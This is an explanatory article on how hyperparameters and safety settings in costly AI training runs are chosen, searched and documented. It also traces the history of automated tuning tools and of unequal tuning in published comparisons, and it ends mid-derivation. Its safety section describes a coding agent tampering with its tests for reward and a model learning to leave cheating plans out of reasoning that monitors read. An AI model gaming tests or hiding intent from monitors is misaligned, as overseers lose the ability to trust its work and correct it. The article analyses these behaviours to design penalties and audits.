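# How hyperparameters and safety settings are chosen, compared and recorded in costly AI training runs

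## What is chosen in a large training run and what a record of it should hold

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word is. The function contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer runs the network over a very large body of text, measures how badly it predicted each next word, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. People must choose other numbers before training starts, such as how far each shift should go, how much text to process between shifts, and what share of the text should be computer code. A *hyperparameter* is a setting of this kind, which the developer chooses and the model does not learn from data. A *configuration* is the full set of hyperparameter values in one run.

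For a small model, a developer can find a good configuration by training many times and keeping the best result. A developer cannot do this for the largest models, so it chooses most of the configuration from indirect evidence and then trains once. These choices affect what the model costs and how well it works, and some now affect whether it cheats, deceives its users or helps with an attack. Outsiders can check the choices only if the developer recorded what it chose and how.

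### The settings, stage by stage

Pretraining comes first and takes in most of the text, which the computer handles as *tokens* (words or fragments of words). After each batch of tokens an algorithm called the optimizer updates the parameters. The usual one for language models is AdamW, and Ranganath (2026), in *Navigating LLM Valley*, a survey of optimizers, gives a simplified version of its update, which comes to this:

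$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,(u + \lambda\theta), \qquad u = \frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

$\theta$ is a parameter and $\Delta\theta$ is its change in one step. The gradient is the direction and steepness of the error at $\theta$, $m$ is a running average of recent gradients, $v$ is a running average of their squares, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The fraction $u$ is rarely much larger than one in size, so the *learning rate* $\eta$ roughly caps how far a parameter can move in one step. *Weight decay*, $\lambda$, pulls every parameter a little towards zero, which makes the network less likely to rely on a few very large values.

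*Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025), a paper on growing larger models out of smaller ones, lists a maximum learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1 for a model with 3 billion parameters. At those values, one step moves a parameter by about 0.0003 at most, and weight decay shrinks it by 0.003 per cent. Over 10,000 steps at the full rate, weight decay alone would shrink the parameter by about 26 per cent if the gradient updates did nothing to offset it. If the learning rate is too high, the updates overshoot and the error can grow without limit, which engineers call divergence. A rate that is too low wastes computing time.

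The rate also changes during the run, on a *schedule*. Most schedules begin with a warmup, a gradual rise from near zero, because early in training AdamW's running averages are inaccurate and large networks are unstable. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the technical report on a model from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes a schedule over 20 trillion tokens in which the rate rises to 0.00025 during the first 200 billion, stays there, and falls to a hundredth of that over the last 5 trillion.

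*Batch size* is the amount of text used for each update. A larger batch averages out more of the noise in the gradient but leaves fewer updates for the same amount of text. The 3-billion-parameter model in *Beyond Sunk Costs* used 1,024 sequences of up to 4,096 tokens, or about 4 million tokens per update. The *data mixture* sets how much of each kind of text the model sees, and therefore what it becomes good at. *Data Darwinism Part I* (2026), on scientific text as training data, starts from a mixture of 80.2 per cent web pages, 11.2 per cent code and 8.5 per cent mathematics. Some developers change the mixture partway through training. NVIDIA's engineers, for example, favoured diverse data in the first phase and high-quality data in the second.

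Post-training then turns a text predictor into an assistant or an agent that carries out tasks. Part of it is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, with its own learning rate and batch size. The rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader (a program or another model) scores the attempt, and the optimizer makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score $R = w_1r_1 + w_2r_2 + \dots$ usually combines several components $r_i$, and the developer chooses the *reward weights* $w_i$ that set how much each one counts. If a programming task gives nearly all the weight to passing the tests and almost none to readability, the model will drift towards code that passes but that few people can follow.

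Before release, the developer decides which saved version of the model to offer, to whom, and after what tests. It may also publish a *system card*, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the path to release into research, use by the company's staff, and use by outsiders, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

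### Safety settings

Some of these choices exist to shape or limit harmful behaviour. They fall roughly into four kinds, though a single safeguard often combines several.

Reward and penalty weights are the most direct. In September 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published guidelines for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they include tuning graders to penalise models that exploit their test environments. How large should such a penalty be? Suppose a coding agent earns 1 point when its program passes the tests and loses $w$ points when the grader catches it tampering with them. If tampering always makes the tests pass and the grader catches it with probability $q$, tampering earns $1 - wq$ on average. Honest work earns $p$, the chance that the agent can really solve the task. Honesty therefore pays better only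 if

$$w > \frac{1-p}{q}.$$

On a hard task, with $p = 0.3$ and a grader that catches half of all tampering, the penalty weight must exceed 1.4. Training would still favour tampering at a weight of 1, even though that penalty equals the whole reward for success. Judging a penalty weight therefore requires knowing how well the grader detects tampering.

Data shares and filters apply earlier, to the data the model learns from. A developer can set the proportion of post-training examples in which the model refuses a dangerous request, or the score above which a classifier (an automatic sorter of documents) removes a text. A stricter cutoff removes more hazardous material but also more ordinary chemistry. OpenAI's guidelines recommend cleaning training datasets with AI agents and manual review, partly so that training does not reward a model for exploiting a faulty task.

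A less obvious setting is what the automated graders are allowed to see. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and human or automated monitors read it for signs of bad intent. If a grader also reads it and marks the model down for writing that it plans to cheat, the model can recover the lost points either by not cheating or by no longer writing about it. Leaving the plan out may be easier to learn, and monitors would then find no sign of it in the reasoning. OpenAI's guidelines therefore keep the reasoning hidden from graders.

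Thresholds determine when training stops or a release waits. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, sets two levels. At "High", the company does not deploy a model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, regardless of its release plans. A time limit can be a safety setting too, just as a penalty weight is. Under the monitoring rules in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers an alert, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

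### Why the final run happens once

Engineers call the full-scale run that produces the model the *final run*. Trying five learning rates at that scale would cost five times as much as one run and produce four models that nobody would use. Settings also interact. The best learning rate depends on the batch size, among other things, so tuning settings one at a time can miss the best combination. Five settings with four candidate values each make 1,024 configurations. Results also vary with the random starting point, so a developer would have to run the same configuration more than once to know whether a small difference was real.

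Evidence also arrives late. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes a schedule in which the learning rate starts to fall only after 15 trillion tokens, so NVIDIA had completed three quarters of the run before it could observe how the decay behaved at full scale. Very capable models can also do damage during reinforcement learning. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered evidence about the model's behaviour from smaller runs.

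Developers respond by tuning mostly on *proxy runs*, smaller or shorter runs whose results they hope will carry over. These results can be misleading, and Ranganath warns that an optimizer may beat AdamW at small scale but lose its lead at larger scale once researchers have tuned both carefully. Developers also make many choices after the expensive part of training is over. NVIDIA's team averaged the parameters of saved versions of its model in many ways, over windows from 125 billion to 1 trillion tokens, and picked the final version from that large set. Each candidate required some arithmetic and an evaluation but no new training. A record of only the settings fixed on the first day would omit this selection.

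### Value, search and reason

A record of a training choice can hold the value, the search that led to it, and the reason for it. Published papers report these in varying combinations. The optimizer description in *Data Darwinism Part I* gives a value, a learning rate of 0.0003 that stays constant after a warmup of 2,000 steps. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) documents part of a search. It lists eight candidate learning rates for fine-tuning, between 0.0000005 and 0.001, and says the choice among them was based on the best result on AlpacaEval, an automated test of how well a model responds to instructions.

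All three appear in the appendix of *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), for different settings. The researchers chose a learning rate of 0.001 for one group of experiments from trials on models with 101, 143 and 192 million parameters. For another group, they list 0.0003 without mentioning any trials. They explain that they kept the rate constant after warmup because a decaying rate depends on the planned length of the run, so versions of the model saved at different points would not be directly comparable.

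A search has four parts. The *search space* is the settings the developer was prepared to try and the range of values for each. The *tuning budget* is the number of trials or the amount of computing spent on them. The *selection rule* is the stated criterion for picking a winner. The *trial history* is the ordered list of every configuration tried, including failures, with its result. An invented example shows what a full entry for a learning rate of 0.0003 could look like.

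| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Value | Peak learning rate of 0.0003 |
| Search space | 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001 and 0.003, with every other setting constant |
| Tuning budget | Eight proxy runs of a 200-million-parameter model: two per rate, from different random starting points |
| Selection rule (dated before the first run) | Lowest average error on unseen text, among rates at which neither run diverged |
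| Trial history, in order | 0.0001: 3.13 and 3.12; 0.0003: 3.06 and 3.05; 0.001: 3.04 and diverged; 0.003: diverged twice |
| Reason | Divergence in the final run could cost weeks, so the team accepts a slightly higher error in exchange for stability |

An outsider who has only the chosen value can copy it. A record of the search also lets them reapply the rule, which eliminates the two highest rates and favors 0.0003 over 0.0001 because its average error is lower (3.055 against 3.125). The record exposes weak points in the search as well. The lowest error in the table came from a run at 0.001, but the other run at that rate diverged, which readers would not have known if the developer had listed only successful runs. Nobody tried a rate between 0.0003 and 0.001. The recorded reason explains why the rule puts stability first, so a critic can dispute it, for example by questioning whether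 divergence in a model this small is good evidence of how one a thousand times larger would behave.

The record should include dates because a developer can write a rule after seeing the results, and the finished table would look the same. A record of the search is also useful beyond the single run. Researchers began to press for checklists of such details after finding that unequal tuning could reverse published comparisons between methods.

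Penalty weights need the same entries but a more complicated selection rule. The example has one measure, error on unseen text, and lower is better. A heavier penalty may reduce cheating but also make the model worse at its job, so the rule has to state how much performance the developer will give up for less cheating, or the reverse, or set a minimum standard for each. That choice depends on how much harm the developer considers acceptable, which trial results cannot determine. The recorded reason therefore matters more for a safety setting than for a learning rate, and since 2024 laws and laboratories' own rules have increasingly called for written reasons. The most ambitious form is the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough in a stated setting. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation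 should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and treats full safety cases as an aspiration.

### Who reads the record, and what they can check

The public, a regulator and an auditor bound to confidentiality have different uses for such a record. Competitors and attackers can also read whatever is published, so publication can give competitors a data mixture that was expensive to find, and a precise account of a safeguard can help attackers defeat it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that developers may legitimately keep many details secret, and argue that openness alone therefore cannot justify trust. A regulator may have the legal power to demand documents and punish false ones but lack the staff to interpret a trial history.

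An auditor can see more than the public and usually has more specialised skill than a regulator. By frontier AI auditing, Brundage and colleagues mean that outsiders rigorously check whether what a developer says about safety and security is true, and judge its models and working methods by the standards that apply to them. The auditors need extensive access to confidential material for this, under arrangements that keep it secure. Part of an audit team might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full text.

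The usefulness of a redacted report depends on the terms of redaction. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. Apollo's access includes saved versions of models, relevant training data and records of interventions in training. The terms, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, allow OpenAI to ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, even evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but objects that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

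A choice is *auditable* when the developer's record lets an outsider check that the developer made the choice as stated and on the evidence stated. A claim that a choice is auditable must say which outsider can check it. If only an outsider such as Apollo could check the learning rate in the example, everyone else would have to take its word. The record must also resist later editing. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines recommend write-once storage for the transcripts of AI agents, and a trial history could be stored the same way.

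A run is *reproducible*, by contrast, if another team that repeats the work with the same code, data and configuration gets the same result, or one close to it. Hardly anyone outside a large laboratory could afford to reproduce a final run. An auditor could still test the choice without repeating the final run, by rerunning one or two of the eight small proxy runs, comparing the errors with the trial history and applying the selection rule. In open research, a team often publishes its code, data and every value, so others can repeat the training, but doesn't report how many learning rates it tried before it settled on 0.0003.

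Neither property makes a model safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, which is a claim about the system's effects in the world. A developer could honestly record, and an auditor could confirm, that the developer tried three penalty weights, that the lightest gave the best programming scores and the most tampering, and that the developer chose the lightest for its scores.

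## 2007–2018: tuning becomes an automated procedure with a trial history

A program that tunes settings usually has to record what it tried, since it uses earlier results to decide what to try next, whereas a person tuning by hand may never write this down. Such programs came out of *algorithm configuration*, the research field that automates the choice of an algorithm's settings. Much of the field's early work was on solvers, programs that search for answers to hard logical or optimisation problems. A solver often finishes in seconds, so researchers could run thousands of trials.

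### SPEAR and ParamILS

SPEAR is a solver that Domagoj Babić wrote to help find errors in software. It takes a long formula of true-or-false variables and determines whether any assignment makes the formula true, which is known as the satisfiability (SAT) problem. A formula can encode, for instance, whether a program will ever try to read from an empty memory address. *Boosting Verification by Automatic Tuning of Decision Procedures* (Hutter, Babić and colleagues, 2007) describes how Babić first tuned SPEAR himself. He spent a week improving its performance, partly by adjusting about twenty settings on a few small and medium-sized problems. The tuned solver roughly matched MiniSAT, a leading solver of the time, on hardware problems and easy software problems, but fell behind on hard software problems.

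The team then used ParamILS, a tuning program. By then SPEAR had 26 adjustable settings, including the rule for picking the next variable to guess (20 options) and the frequency of restarts. With three to eight candidate values for each numerical setting, there were about $8 \times 10^{17}$ possible configurations.

ParamILS begins as most people do, by changing one setting at a time and keeping only the changes that make the solver faster. When no single change helps, changing two settings at once still might, so ParamILS alters several at random, repeats the one-at-a-time search from there, and keeps the better of the two final configurations. It repeats this until time runs out.

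The researchers tuned on half of their problems and measured on the other half. They ran ten copies of ParamILS in parallel, for two days on the hardware problems and three on the software problems. On the unseen half, average solving time fell from 341 to 75 seconds for hardware, a factor of 4.5, and from 787 to 1.35 seconds for software, a factor of over 500. These averages exclude problems that the hand-tuned version could not solve in 10,000 seconds. The software set had four of these, and the tuned version solved each in under 20 seconds. Part of the factor of 500 comes from a weak starting point, but tuned SPEAR was also over 100 times faster than MiniSAT on the software problems. It later won a category of a 2007 solver competition, according to the University of British Columbia's *SAT algorithms we configured & parameter values considered*.

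An earlier round of tuning on a general mix of problems had made SPEAR about 2 times faster on the hardware set and 78 times faster on the software set. *ParamILS* (Hutter, Hoos and colleagues, 2014), a longer account of the tuning program, reports speedups of 1.3 and 20 times for general tuning on the same two sets. Without the trials behind each figure, a reader cannot tell whether the figures are for different versions or one of them is wrong.

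*ParamILS* also defines the list of runs that the program keeps:

$$\mathbf{R} = \big((\theta_1,\pi_1,s_1,\kappa_1,o_1),\ \dots,\ (\theta_n,\pi_n,s_n,\kappa_n,o_n)\big)$$

Each entry in ParamILS's list of runs holds the configuration $\theta$, the problem $\pi$, the random seed $s$ (the number that fixes the program's random choices), the time limit $\kappa$ and the observed cost $o$, which is usually the running time. The list is a trial history that includes failures. ParamILS looks up old runs before it starts new ones, so missing entries would slow it down.

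Every entry includes the time limit because ParamILS varies it. Suppose the best configuration so far solved 100 problems in a total of 10 seconds, and a new one is still working on its first problem after 10 seconds. The new one can no longer be faster, so ParamILS stops it. With this early stopping and two days of computing per search, the researchers tuned CPLEX, a commercial optimiser with about 80 settings. Its maker had put great effort into the defaults, but tuning made CPLEX between 2 and 23 times faster on average on four of five problem sets.

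### SMAC: predict, choose, race

ParamILS uses its past runs mainly to decide which of two configurations is better, whereas SMAC, from 2011, uses them to predict how untried configurations would perform. *Sequential Model-Based Optimization for General Algorithm Configuration*, by Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, describes a program that runs the default configuration once and then repeats three steps.

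SMAC first fits a random forest to all trials so far. The forest has ten decision trees, each built from a different random sample of the trials. Each tree sorts trials with questions such as "is the restart interval above 100?" and then predicts a running time. SMAC uses the average of the ten predictions as its forecast and their spread as a measure of uncertainty. It also gives the trees facts about each problem, such as its size, so the model can predict how a configuration would do on problems where it has not yet been tried.

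The next step is to choose what to try. SMAC ranks candidates by *expected improvement*, the average amount by which a configuration would beat the best one so far, counting a loss as zero:

$$EI(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(c_{\text{best}} - c(\theta),\ 0)\big]$$

Suppose the best configuration takes 10 seconds. If the model is sure that candidate A takes 9 seconds, A's expected improvement is 1 second. Candidate B is equally likely to take 5 or 17 seconds. Its average of 11 is worse than the current best, but its expected improvement is $0.5 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 0 = 2.5$ seconds, so SMAC prefers B. The measure therefore favours configurations that look good and also those about which the model knows little. SMAC actually predicts the logarithm of the running time, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If that logarithm follows a bell curve, the average works out to

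$$EI(\theta) = c_{\text{best}}\,\Phi(v) - e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}\,\Phi(v-\sigma), \qquad v = \frac{\ln c_{\text{best}} - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below $x$. Computing this takes no solver runs, so SMAC can score more than 10,000 candidates per round. It alternates the highest-ranked ones with configurations drawn at random, in case the model is wrong.

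SMAC then tests each chosen configuration against the best so far. If the best has eight runs on record, SMAC runs the challenger on one of the same problems with the same seed, then on two more, then four, then the last. After each batch, it compares their averages on the problems both have run and drops the challenger as soon as its average is worse. A challenger that remains after all eight becomes the new best. SMAC usually rejects a bad configuration after only a run or two, but it does not require a statistically significant difference, so it can also reject a good one after an unlucky start.

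Hutter and colleagues ran each tuning program 25 times on six collections of problems, with five hours per search. SMAC came first, or was statistically indistinguishable from first, on all six. On one CPLEX collection it cut the average time from 4.87 seconds to 1.20, while ParamILS cut it to 2.71. But the 2011 version of SMAC could not stop slow runs early. On another CPLEX collection, with a limit of 10,000 seconds per run, one search used up its two days on 49 runs, and SMAC's results were three times worse than those of ParamILS. *The Configurable SAT Solver Challenge (CSSC)* (2015) describes a later version of SMAC that could stop slow runs early.

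*Auto-WEKA* (2012) applied SMAC beyond solvers, using it to choose a machine-learning method and its hyperparameters together. *SMAC3* (2021), which describes a later version of the program, reports successful searches over more than 300 solver settings. Researchers also found ways to start a search from the results of earlier ones, which cut some searches from days to hours, according to *A Survey of Methods for Automated Algorithm Configuration* (2022). A complete record of such a search must also include the earlier trials, because they influenced what SMAC tried.

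An outsider with the trial history, search space, code and random seed could refit SMAC's random forest and check that it leads to the same next trial. Some language models now propose trials, which makes this check harder.

### Random search and irace

Much simpler methods can work nearly as well. In 2012 James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio argued for drawing configurations at random instead of laying them out on a grid. If a developer can run nine trials to tune a learning rate and a weight decay, a grid tests only three values of each, while random draws test nine. When only the learning rate matters much, the developer therefore learns about nine learning rates instead of three. Random search is also easy to document, because the ranges, sampling rule, seed and number of trials are enough to regenerate the list of configurations, though not their results.

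Hutter and colleagues tested a version of SMAC that kept the race but drew every challenger at random. It was among the best on two of the six collections. It did much worse with CPLEX's 76 settings, reaching 2.81 seconds on the collection where SMAC had reached 1.20. Results were similarly mixed in earlier experiments with ParamILS, where random search with early stopping came within 1 per cent of a basic version of ParamILS in two of five cases and was clearly worse in two others.

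The tuning program irace is a middle ground between random sampling and building a full model. It draws a batch of configurations, runs them on one problem after another, and removes those that a statistical test shows to be worse than the leaders. It then draws a new batch close to the survivors and repeats the process. Eliminations based on this test are easier to defend than those based on SMAC's quick comparisons, but irace needs more runs to eliminate a poor configuration.

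### Successive halving, Hyperband and BOHB

Neural networks allow another saving, because a partly trained network can already take a test. Researchers call the automated tuning of learning rates, batch sizes and the like hyperparameter optimisation, which He, Zhao and Chu (2019), in *AutoML*, distinguish from the search for a network's architecture. *Successive halving* trains many configurations briefly, keeps the best and trains those for longer. Despite the name, it often keeps a third. If one unit is a fixed amount of training, a search over 27 configurations could go like this:

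| Round | Configurations | Units for each | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 1 | 27 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 4 | 1 | 27 | 27 |

The search uses 108 units of training. Training all 27 configurations in full would use $27 \times 27 = 729$. If each survivor continues from its saved state instead of starting again, the search uses 81.

Successive halving uses early results to predict later ones, and these predictions are sometimes wrong. A configuration with a low learning rate often improves slowly at first and overtakes others later. If the configuration that would have scored best after 27 units ranks tenth after one, the method drops it in the first round. The record then shows its poor early score but not how well it would have done later.

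This happened in the solver experiments. On the fifth CPLEX problem set, ParamILS tuned with a limit of 300 seconds per run and found a configuration that also did well on new problems under that limit, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers allowed an hour per run. In another search, ParamILS cut runs off so early that every one counted as a failure, and it returned a configuration that solved none of the test problems. Short trials worked better than expected in the general tuning of SPEAR. The team allowed only 10 seconds per run and feared poor results on harder problems, but the automatically tuned version handled those better than the hand-tuned one.

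Hyperband, which Lisha Li and colleagues published in 2018, runs successive halving several times, varying the number of configurations and how long each trains before the first cut. With a maximum of 27 units per configuration, it starts one search with 27 configurations at 1 unit, another with 12 at 3 units and a third with 6 at 9 units, and trains 4 more in full. The total is 423 units for 49 configurations. A configuration that improves slowly at first has a chance if it falls into one of the later groups, but most of the 49 can still be dropped early.

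Hyperband draws its configurations at random. In BOHB, also from 2018, Stefan Falkner, Aaron Klein and Frank Hutter kept Hyperband's schedule but replaced most of the random draws with a model. The model estimates where good and bad results cluster in the search space, then proposes configurations that are likely among the good results and unlikely among the bad ones. BOHB bases the model on the longest training length for which it has enough results, so its trial history must record the training length with every score. Hyperband's history must do the same, or a reader might compare a network trained for 1 unit with one trained for 27.

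### Which settings mattered

A trial history can also show which settings affected the results. In this invented example with two learning rates and two batch sizes, the numbers are errors, so lower is better.

| | Small batch | Large batch |
|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| High learning rate | 3.4 | 4.4 |

*Functional ANOVA*, which Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown adapted to this purpose in 2014, divides the variation in results among the settings. It writes the result $f$ as an overall average, plus an effect for each setting, plus effects for combinations:

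$$f(\theta) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(\theta_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(\theta_i,\theta_j) + \dots$$

The average error is 3.5. Low learning rates average 3.1 and high ones 3.9, so the learning rate moves the error by 0.4 either way and contributes $0.4^2 = 0.16$ of the total variance of 0.29, or 55 per cent. Batch size moves the error by 0.3 either way and contributes 0.09, or 31 per cent. The remaining 0.04, or 14 per cent, comes from the combination, because a high learning rate raises the error more when the batch is large. Real searches never try every configuration, so the method first fits a random forest to the trials and analyses the forest's predictions.

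*Ablation analysis*, from Chris Fawcett and Holger Hoos, compares two configurations, such as a default and its tuned replacement. It changes the settings one at a time from the first configuration to the second, making the most helpful change at each step. Between the worst cell in the table (4.4) and the best (3.0), lowering the learning rate first gains 1.2 and then shrinking the batch gains 0.2, so ablation would attribute 86 per cent of the improvement to the learning rate. In the opposite order, the batch would gain 1.0 and the learning rate 0.4, so each setting's share of the improvement depends heavily on the order of the changes.

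Anyone with a full trial history can apply functional ANOVA without new training, but its percentages depend on the search space. If the developer had included a learning rate so high that training diverged, functional ANOVA would attribute nearly all the variation to the learning rate. Ablation normally needs new runs for the steps between the two configurations, but it can show which changes made this model better than the previous one, which is what a critic is more likely to ask.

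### AlphaGo

Most of these methods were developed on trials that cost little to run. AlphaGo, the program from the London company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was an early test on an expensive system. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2018) report in *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* that the team used Bayesian optimisation to tune the program repeatedly during development. Much like SMAC, this method models past trials and chooses the next one by expected improvement. DeepMind's version used a Gaussian process, which predicts a smooth curve near the results so far and becomes less certain further from them.

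AlphaGo combined neural networks that evaluate positions with a search through possible moves. The team tuned between 3 and 10 of the search settings at a time, and used methods it already trusted to train the networks. It had first tested each setting separately, playing 1,000 games between AlphaGo and a fixed version of itself for every value. Testing one value took about 6.7 hours on 400 graphics processors, so testing five values for each of six settings would have taken 8.3 days.

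With Bayesian optimisation, the team played only 50 games per configuration. The standard error of a win rate $p$ over $N$ games is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, so at a win rate of 50 per cent it rose from 1.6 to 7.1 percentage points. The team gave the model the standard error with every result, so that a run of lucky wins would not distort its estimates too much. At the earlier speed, testing 200 configurations would take just under three days.

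Before the match with Lee Sedol, two rounds of tuning raised AlphaGo's win rate against the untuned version from 50 per cent to 63.2 and 64.4 per cent. A tuned formula for dividing up its thinking time won 66.5 per cent of games against a fixed 30 seconds per move. The best values were far from those chosen by hand, and because the settings interacted, the team could not have found some of them even by tuning two at a time. AlphaGo judged positions partly by playing quick simulated games to the end. Successive rounds of tuning gave these games less and less weight, which led DeepMind to drop them from later versions.

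All these gains were in games against other versions of AlphaGo, so they do not show how much tuning helped against human opponents. The paper states the selection rule (the highest win rate that the model predicts) and the ranges for the thinking-time formula, but it does not list the trials, so readers cannot apply the rule themselves. *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that DeepMind also used Bayesian optimisation to set the hyperparameters of AlphaGo Zero, a successor, and reused them for AlphaZero. Explaining AlphaZero's settings would therefore require the trial history of AlphaGo Zero.

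### Faults that spoil the record

An automated search can produce a long, tidy trial history that is wrong. Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter list seven faults from their own experiments and other people's in *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (2017; final journal version 2019).

| Fault | Case | Effect on the record |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting the program under tuning | The solver Glucose seemed faster with settings that made it call some satisfiable formulas unsatisfiable | The winning entry rests on wrong answers |
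| Failing to stop runs at the time limit | Leftover runs piled up until a 16-core machine became unreachable | Later times are too long, and no entry shows where the error begins |
| Slow file system | Hundreds of parallel searches made some runs take 200 times as long | The times partly measure the storage system |
| Running the program differently for each tuner | A longer file path changed running times by up to 20 per cent | Two trial histories are not comparable |
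| Tuning to a random seed | A configuration tuned on one seed did very well on it and poorly on others | The score is genuine but depends on luck |
| Tuning to the training problems | Scores of the solver Lingeling on training and test problems barely correlated (0.15) | The winner may be no better than the default on new problems |
| Tuning to one type of machine | One solver beat another on Amazon's machines and lost to it on a university cluster | The ranking may hold only for the recorded hardware |

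If a run returns a wrong answer or its running time is measured incorrectly, its entry in the trial history is false, and rereading the history will not reveal the error. In the clearest case, SMAC was set to minimise the running time of the solver Glucose, and within 300 to 3,000 seconds it found configurations that triggered a bug and finished sooner. The coding agent in the earlier penalty example similarly improves its score by tampering with its tests. Eggensperger and colleagues recommend having separate code check every answer, enforce the time limit and give any faulty run the worst possible score. An outsider would need to see that code as well as the trial history to know what a score means.

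If a configuration is tuned to a particular seed, set of problems or machine, every entry in the trial record can be true and the conclusion still too broad. Tests on new seeds and unseen problems can expose this, if they weren't used to choose the configuration. Eggensperger and colleagues advise running several searches, choosing among their results using only the training problems, and testing only the chosen configuration on the rest. They also rule out tuning the seed or any setting that determines whether a run counts as a success. A developer could break these rules and still publish a complete list of trials, so the record should show when the selection rule was set and when the final tests were run.

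Eggensperger and colleagues still consider automated tuning more reproducible in many cases than manual tuning, which relies on an expert's experience and intuition. Others can repeat an automated search if the developer publishes the search space. The catalogue gives examples of each fault but no estimate of how common any of them is in published work.

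## 2017 onward: unequal tuning is found to reverse published comparisons

Many machine-learning papers claim that a new method scores higher than an older one. A score depends on both the method and how thoroughly it was tuned. If researchers spend three weeks tuning their own method but run the older one with the settings from its original paper, the extra tuning may account for the whole difference. From 2017 on, several groups tuned competing methods more carefully and more equally, and some well-known rankings changed or disappeared.

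### Language models, image generators and game-playing agents

By 2017 researchers had proposed several replacements for the LSTM, a network from 1997 that reads a text word by word and carries a memory forward. Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom automatically tuned the LSTM and some newer designs as language models, and the LSTM performed best. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Show Your Work* that the LSTM's result on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text, took 1,500 rounds of Bayesian optimisation. If a new network loses to that LSTM after only 50 trials, nobody can tell whether the network is worse or needed more tuning. A win would still stand, because further tuning could only raise the new network's score.

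Mario Lucic and colleagues examined generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Researchers had published many variants, each with a claimed improvement. Most variants reached similar scores when given enough tuning and restarts from different random seeds, and none consistently beat the original.

Peter Henderson and colleagues showed that chance alone can produce a difference in results. In one reinforcement learning experiment, they ran the same algorithm ten times with identical hyperparameters, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed as if they came from two different algorithms. Papers in the field often reported averages over five runs or fewer.

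### How the search space picks the winner

A developer can give two methods the same number of trials and still favour one by choosing which settings to vary. Choi and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, repeated a well-known comparison in which Adam, the forerunner of AdamW, had done worse than simpler optimizers on image classification. When they tuned only the initial learning rate, as the original study had, they got the same result. When they also tuned the momentum setting and $\epsilon$, all four optimizers reached nearly the same error on test images. When they tuned every optimizer setting in another published comparison, Adam came first, momentum second and plain gradient descent last.

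There is a mathematical reason to expect that order. Plain gradient descent moves each parameter by the learning rate times the current gradient. Momentum uses a running average of gradients instead, and turns into plain gradient descent if the average has no memory. Adam divides that running average $m$ by $\sqrt{v}+\epsilon$. Most people leave $\epsilon$ at a tiny value, but if it is far larger than $\sqrt{v}$, then

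$$\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon} \approx \frac{\eta}{\epsilon}\,m,$$

which is momentum with a learning rate of $\eta/\epsilon$. A fully tuned Adam should therefore never do worse than momentum, since it can imitate it. A search that leaves $\epsilon$ at its default cannot find those settings.

The argument assumes a budget large enough to search all the settings, which few researchers have. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) describes a test with two search spaces for AdamW, a narrow one contained within a broad one. The broad space cannot do worse if trials are unlimited, because it includes every configuration in the narrow one. But either space can give the better result when the number of trials is fixed, since a broad search uses many of its trials on poor settings. The paper adds that researchers still do not routinely report their search spaces, and that it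 is easy to pick one that makes a baseline look weak.

### Expected validation performance

If the best method depends on the budget, a paper could report each method's performance at every budget instead of one best score. Dodge and colleagues showed how to calculate this from trials a developer has already run. They call it *expected validation performance* because developers compare configurations on validation data, which are examples they keep out of training.

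Suppose a developer has tried configurations drawn at random, and let $V$ be the score of one random trial. The best of $n$ trials is at most $v$ only if all $n$ scores are at most $v$, which has probability $P(V \le v)^n$. The best is below $v$ with probability $P(V < v)^n$. The difference is the probability that the best score is exactly $v$, so the expected best is

$$\mathbb{E}[V^*_n] = \sum_v v\,\big[P(V\le v)^n - P(V<v)^n\big].$$

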